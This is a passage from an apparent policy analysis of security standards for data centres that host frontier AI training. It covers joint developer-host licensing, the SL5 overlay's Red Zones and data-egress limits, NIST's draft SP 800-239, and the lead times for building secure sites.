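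Part 21 somewhat weakens the case for a joint licence, because it shows that a regulator can require reports from a supplier, enter its premises and punish its officers without putting it on the licence. A joint licence mainly adds approval before training starts and the host's signature on the details of the run. These matter most at a single-tenant site, where the host builds controls for one developer and much of the evidence is specific to the site.

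### The case against

Joint responsibility can make it unclear who should act. The NRC's papers use "licensee" in two ways. The amendment for MEAG applies it to Southern Nuclear alone, while the NRC's *Main Control Room Emergency Habitability System (VES) Design Changes* applies it to all the Vogtle companies. This causes little trouble at Vogtle because the detailed conditions name Southern Nuclear. If a training licence required "the licensees" to detect a theft, each company might leave the job to the other.

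The licence could avoid this by making one company responsible for each control and the developer responsible for the combined result, which is consistent with the international principle of prime responsibility. But the more carefully the licence separates the two companies' duties, the more it resembles a developer's licence that also places direct duties on the host.

Hosts would also worry about paying for a developer's mistakes. If AWS had held a joint licence with Capital One, it would have had to explain why it should not share the penalty for a firewall that the bank misconfigured. A clear licence could protect the host from the fine, but not from losing rent during a suspension, which was about $1.15 million a day in the earlier example. The hosting contract could require the developer to keep paying rent during a suspension it caused, but that would not protect the host if the developer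 went bankrupt.

Some hosts would respond by raising prices or refusing frontier training. The NRC reports that reactor builders already have difficulty buying from companies unfamiliar with Appendix B. Frontier developers have fewer hosts to choose from, so one refusal could harm them more.

Changing hosts would take longer under a joint licence, which would have to be amended before the new host could start. A sole-applicant licence could let the developer switch hosts first and send the reviewer new evidence afterwards. The delay has a security purpose, because a developer in a hurry might otherwise move to a badly guarded site. But it could also lead the developer to stay too long with a host it no longer trusts.

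## Draft security standards for AI data centres

The NRC can hold a reactor builder to detailed technical rules developed over decades. A reviewer would need a similar list of pass-or-fail requirements before it could certify an AI host or put one on a joint licence. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) conclude that AI data centres lack established standards, guidelines and best practices in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

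Several groups are trying to fill that gap, mostly by building on SP 800-53, the NIST control catalogue behind FedRAMP. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* lists 1,014 active controls and enhancements from the catalogue, in 20 families. An overlay selects some of these controls and adds instructions for one kind of system. A host that already holds a FedRAMP certificate could follow an overlay for AI without starting again.

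### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the most demanding overlay. It aims at SL5, the top of RAND's scale, and assumes state attackers who may spend up to $1 billion on an operation. Version 0.1, dated March 2026 and last updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. The team chose controls that need years of planning, such as those for buildings, chips and vetted staff. The team also expects hosts to meet most controls from existing high-security baselines, so a host that met only these 43 would fall short of SL5. The detailed mapping to those baselines is left for later versions.

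Hosts have had some say in this work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force behind the standard has about 50 participants, including data-centre operators, chip makers and decision-makers from AI companies.

Under the standard, the developer's most sensitive machines sit in a "Red Zone", built like the secure rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and shielding keeps radio signals from escaping. Inside the Red Zone is a "Weight Enclave", a group of machines that can reach the rest of the developer's network only through narrow, controlled connections. The enclave's racks need their own shielding, which must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power.

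#### Four controls and who would operate them

The first control lets only people with the highest of five staff clearances enter a Red Zone without an escort, and requires two authorised people to be present at all times. A visiting engineer from the chip maker needs a cleared escort throughout, and someone must log everything the engineer does. On a rented cluster, the host would be responsible for this. If repairs go on around the clock, keeping two people present takes 336 staff hours a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs at 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave.

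A second control is a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the Weight Enclave. The developer and host would both be responsible for it, as in the earlier responsibility matrix. The standard is stricter than the matrix in that it has no fast network route for approved transfers, so anything too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. For example, a developer moving its finished 2-terabyte model to another site would need someone to carry it there on an encrypted drive.

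The standard also requires two people, at least one with the highest clearance, to approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys. One way to enforce this is to split a key so that neither person can use it alone. The developer would operate this control because it decides who handles the weights. The host would need a similar rule for its own administrators, who could otherwise install firmware that bypasses the developer's approvals.

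The fourth control requires the contract for buying accelerators to specify security features, including attestation, encrypted links between chips, and memory that the host cannot read. Chip makers have to include these features before they send a design to the factory, so the buyer must ask for them years before delivery. The host buys the chips for many rented clusters, but under a programme such as Anthropic Direct the developer would have to ask for them itself.

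These assignments are inferences from how rented clusters work. Thiergart and colleagues address most of their controls to "the organization" and do not divide them between developer and host, but the catalogue text they reproduce requires purchase contracts to allocate responsibility for security. Another control requires a main contractor to pass its security requirements down to its subcontractors. At Nueces County, Lambda would therefore have to pass Anthropic's requirements on to whoever runs the building. That would close some gaps in the chain of contracts, but the companies would still have to negotiate who does what.

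#### What an assessor could not yet measure

Thiergart and colleagues list the maximum rate for outgoing data as an open question. They ask for a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", which each organisation has to define. A host that considered 37 days long enough could let the 2-terabyte model's enclave send 5 megabits per second, while one that wanted theft to take a year would have to set the limit at about half a megabit per second. Both hosts could claim to have the control in place. The standard also requires tests in which someone tries to get data out, but it does not specify how often.

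The draft standard lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify a Red Zone, but leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. For a licence it probably would not, because the host would be certifying its own facility. The draft also does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding.

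Training across several sites is harder still, because the standard requires each Weight Enclave to be in a single facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train one model across them. A developer that trained this way could not meet the standard as written. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but have not resolved it.

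### NIST's draft for the computing environment

NIST published its draft, SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with the high-performance computing systems that scientists use for simulations, because NIST already has a security overlay for those systems. They divide an AI data centre into the same four zones. The table's last column applies these zones to a single-tenant rented cluster, which Guo and Tomlinson do not do.

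| Zone | What it contains | Main difference from scientific computing | Likely operator on a rented cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Servers, accelerators and the fast links between them | Far more accelerators, of more kinds | Host runs the hardware; developer runs the training software |
| Data storage | Training data, checkpoints and finished models | Cheaper storage for vast amounts of unsorted data | Host runs the system; developer controls access and keys |
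| Access | Logins and transfers to and from the outside | A gateway for requests to AI models, and more exposure to attack | Both |
| Management | Remote control of machines, monitoring and logs | More monitoring and more checks on compliance | Mostly the host |

Another difference is that scientists usually compute with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while AI accelerators increasingly use 8-bit ones. Storing a model's weights at 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the time a thief needs to copy them under any given limit on outgoing data.

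#### The gaps that matter for a rented cluster

Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson. They are mainly concerned that a failure can halt a training run. These failures also affect security because they give technicians constant reasons to open servers containing the weights, so a licence could not treat repair visits as rare.

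Firmware is another weak point. The small controller that administrators use to manage each server remotely can install firmware even when the main operating system is off. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker who rents a whole bare-metal server may be able to plant such firmware. The next customer could then get a compromised server, so a developer taking over used servers should ask how the host checked them. Accelerators can also keep remnants of a previous customer's data if the host does not clear their memory properly.

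Guo and Tomlinson also consider periodic audits too static for these sites. They want automated logs at every point where data moves, detailed enough to show who accessed it. The logs must not slow down the computing, which they describe as a significant engineering challenge.

#### Who is responsible in NIST's draft

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among three parties. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the data-centre operator wants protection from its customers' malicious code. Guo and Tomlinson do not provide a table assigning controls to each party. In its alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein interprets the draft as sharing responsibility among all three but placing more emphasis on operators. The firm advises companies to make sure the final version assigns responsibilities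 appropriately.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend sensible measures, such as confidential computing, close monitoring and human approval for critical actions, but they set too few measurable requirements to determine whether a host complies. For example, they note that some high-security sites can limit the speed of their gateways for outgoing data, but they don't suggest a figure.

The draft also leaves out much of what a reviewer would need from a host. It covers only the computing environment, and NIST will deal with the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel in a separate project. A reviewer at Nueces County could use the draft to ask Lambda about its management network, but the draft has no criteria for the guards or the walls.

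NIST took comments on the July draft until 25 September 2026, and a revision may since have replaced it. The final version will be voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein expects it to influence government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have done. NIST also plans a series of overlays on SP 800-53 for AI systems, a project it has renamed "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems". These overlays could eventually supply the specific requirements that SP 800-239 lacks.

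### A gap analysis for one owner and one tenant

The Foundation for American Innovation found many of the same technical gaps in February 2026, but it simplified the question by assuming that one company owns the data centre and is its only tenant. That assumption fits Meta at Prometheus but only partly fits Abilene, which mainly serves OpenAI and has other owners and operators.

The first gap the Foundation identifies concerns traffic inside the cluster. Ordinary data centres inspect what enters and leaves, but during training most traffic travels between accelerators, on links with no inspection point. The Foundation also warns that an intruder in the management network can spread through a whole cluster. It recommends giving that network the strictest protection and treating the systems that store checkpoints as highly privileged.

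Meta could order both changes itself. A developer using a shared cloud would have to ask the host to change a management network that may also serve other customers. The host might reasonably refuse to let one customer approve its firmware updates, since a delay could leave the others exposed to a known flaw. The Foundation's recommendations are still useful in a shared cloud, but someone would have to decide whose approval is required.

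Assuming a single owner also hides a conflict during emergencies. The Foundation notes that lost computing time makes it harder to decide when to isolate a cluster. At Prometheus, Meta would bear both the cost of a pause and the loss if someone stole the weights. At a rented site, the host's night staff might see suspicious traffic and hesitate to cut off a customer paying more than $1 million a day. A certification scheme would have to test whether they could act without waiting for the developer's permission.

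The Foundation acknowledges that other ownership models make the problem much more complex. A host can use its analysis to see which technical subjects a standard should cover, but the analysis was not designed to show how two or three companies should divide responsibility for them.

### A baseline first

IAPS drew on interviews and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It wants governments to develop a standard in phases, starting with today's best practice and later adding protection against the most capable states. A host could then gain a useful certificate before anyone settles the hardest questions about SL5. Governments could require the certificate for procurement or exports, and hosts could show it to customers and insurers.

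IAPS proposed that NIST's Computer Security Division and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write the American version together. Draft SP 800-239 has two authors from those two bodies, so the cooperation has begun, but the draft is an analysis that precedes a standard.

Its other three recommendations address weaknesses that a certificate could not fix alone:

- Governments should pay for research into neglected defences, such as chips that do not leak secrets through their power use or radio emissions.
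- AI companies and governments should share information about attacks and near misses. IAPS points out that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023.
- Western countries should find out which data-centre components come from China and move the important ones to more trusted suppliers.

Sharing near misses would be particularly useful to a certifying body. If three hosts caught intruders trying to reach the same type of server controller, the body could add a test for that weakness before an intruder stole a model.

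RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference sites, by contrast, starts with SL5 protection for a narrow purpose. It uses the one-way links and limited physical access described earlier, along with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The technology exists, but the sites still need detailed design and prototyping, so a host cannot buy one ready-made.

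The design does not cover training. A training site eventually has to release the weights it produces, whereas an inference site can receive weights once and never needs to send them out. Engineers also change their code during training, which conflicts with RAND's fixed software. Thiergart and colleagues try to accommodate training by allowing new code into a Weight Enclave once it has been tested and digitally signed. They forbid engineers to write code interactively inside the enclave, which many engineers would probably find a serious restriction.

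### What a host could be certified against today

The table shows whether an assessor could apply a common test to each of the main host controls in December 2026. It draws on the drafts and on the existing schemes and tests discussed earlier.

| Host control | Could be certified now? | Evidence available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, visitor logs and destruction of drives | Yes, for ordinary threats | FedRAMP and SOC 2 assessments | Proof that the assessment covers the training site |
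| Vetting of technicians | In part | Records showing that the host follows its own rules | An agreed standard for detecting a foreign state's agent |
| Firmware and management network | In part | Attestation reports; general controls on administrators | Common tests for server controllers in AI clusters |
| Checkpoint storage | In part | Checks on encryption, keys and access | Rules that define checkpoints as critical data |
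| Limit on outgoing data | No common pass mark | A trial transfer of a harmless file | An agreed speed and an agreed interval between tests |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Not for private sites | Government rules for secure rooms | An outside accreditor and a settled level of shielding |
| Detecting and stopping weight theft | No | Exercises designed for one cluster | Shared definitions of incidents and rules on who may stop a run |

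A reviewer could therefore certify a host's ordinary physical and administrative security now. This would probably be enough for SL2 and provide part of the evidence for SL3. At higher levels, an assessor would have to examine each site separately and decide what counts as a pass, so two assessors might reach different conclusions about the same site.

Staff vetting shows why some gaps may last. A host can interview technicians and check their references, and Thiergart and colleagues want these checks repeated every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs. But they consider private vetting inherently limited and think companies may need government help. They also question whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they propose.

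The controls that are easiest to certify, such as visitor logs, do not address the worst risks, such as compromised firmware. SecurityWeek describes a ranking of ten AI data-centre risks in which the top five operate below the operating system, are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster. Gaps in certification and a provider's lack of transparency rank eighth.

A certificate would also leave work for the developer. In its audit guidance for AI customers, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits. They should check whether independent assessments cover the customer's own settings and how the two companies have applied the shared-responsibility model. A licensing body could adopt that check immediately because it needs no new technology.

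### Building security in or adding it later

Estimates of how long this would take are rough and depend heavily on the security level. RAND's SL3 proposal allowed six to twelve months. A host could probably add many of the SL3 controls to a working site, because changes to access rules, logs and staff procedures don't require construction.

SL5 takes longer to achieve. Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work had to start then for SL5 to remain possible by 2028 or 2029, which implies a lead time of roughly two to three years. They say hosts cannot retrofit the necessary buildings, chips and workforce at short notice. IAPS also considers building security in from the start simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option.

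The Institute for Security and Technology has a much shorter target of three to six months, but it covers only the time from deciding to activate SL5 to having it in place, and it assumes the developer already has a suitable site, the right chips and vetted staff. Even three months is as long as the 90-day training run in the earlier examples, so the developer would have to activate SL5 before the run began.

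Meanwhile, companies are building data centres quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. IAPS warns that data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Hut 8's River Bend site is due to open in 2027, so its builders have probably had to settle the layout before any of these drafts becomes final.

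A licensing body could publish its requirements in the order builders need them. Rules on walls, shielding and chip features would have to come first, because a host can't easily change those later. The body could set the speed limit for outgoing data shortly before a training run, when the developer knows how large the model will be, as long as the host has already installed equipment that can enforce the limit.
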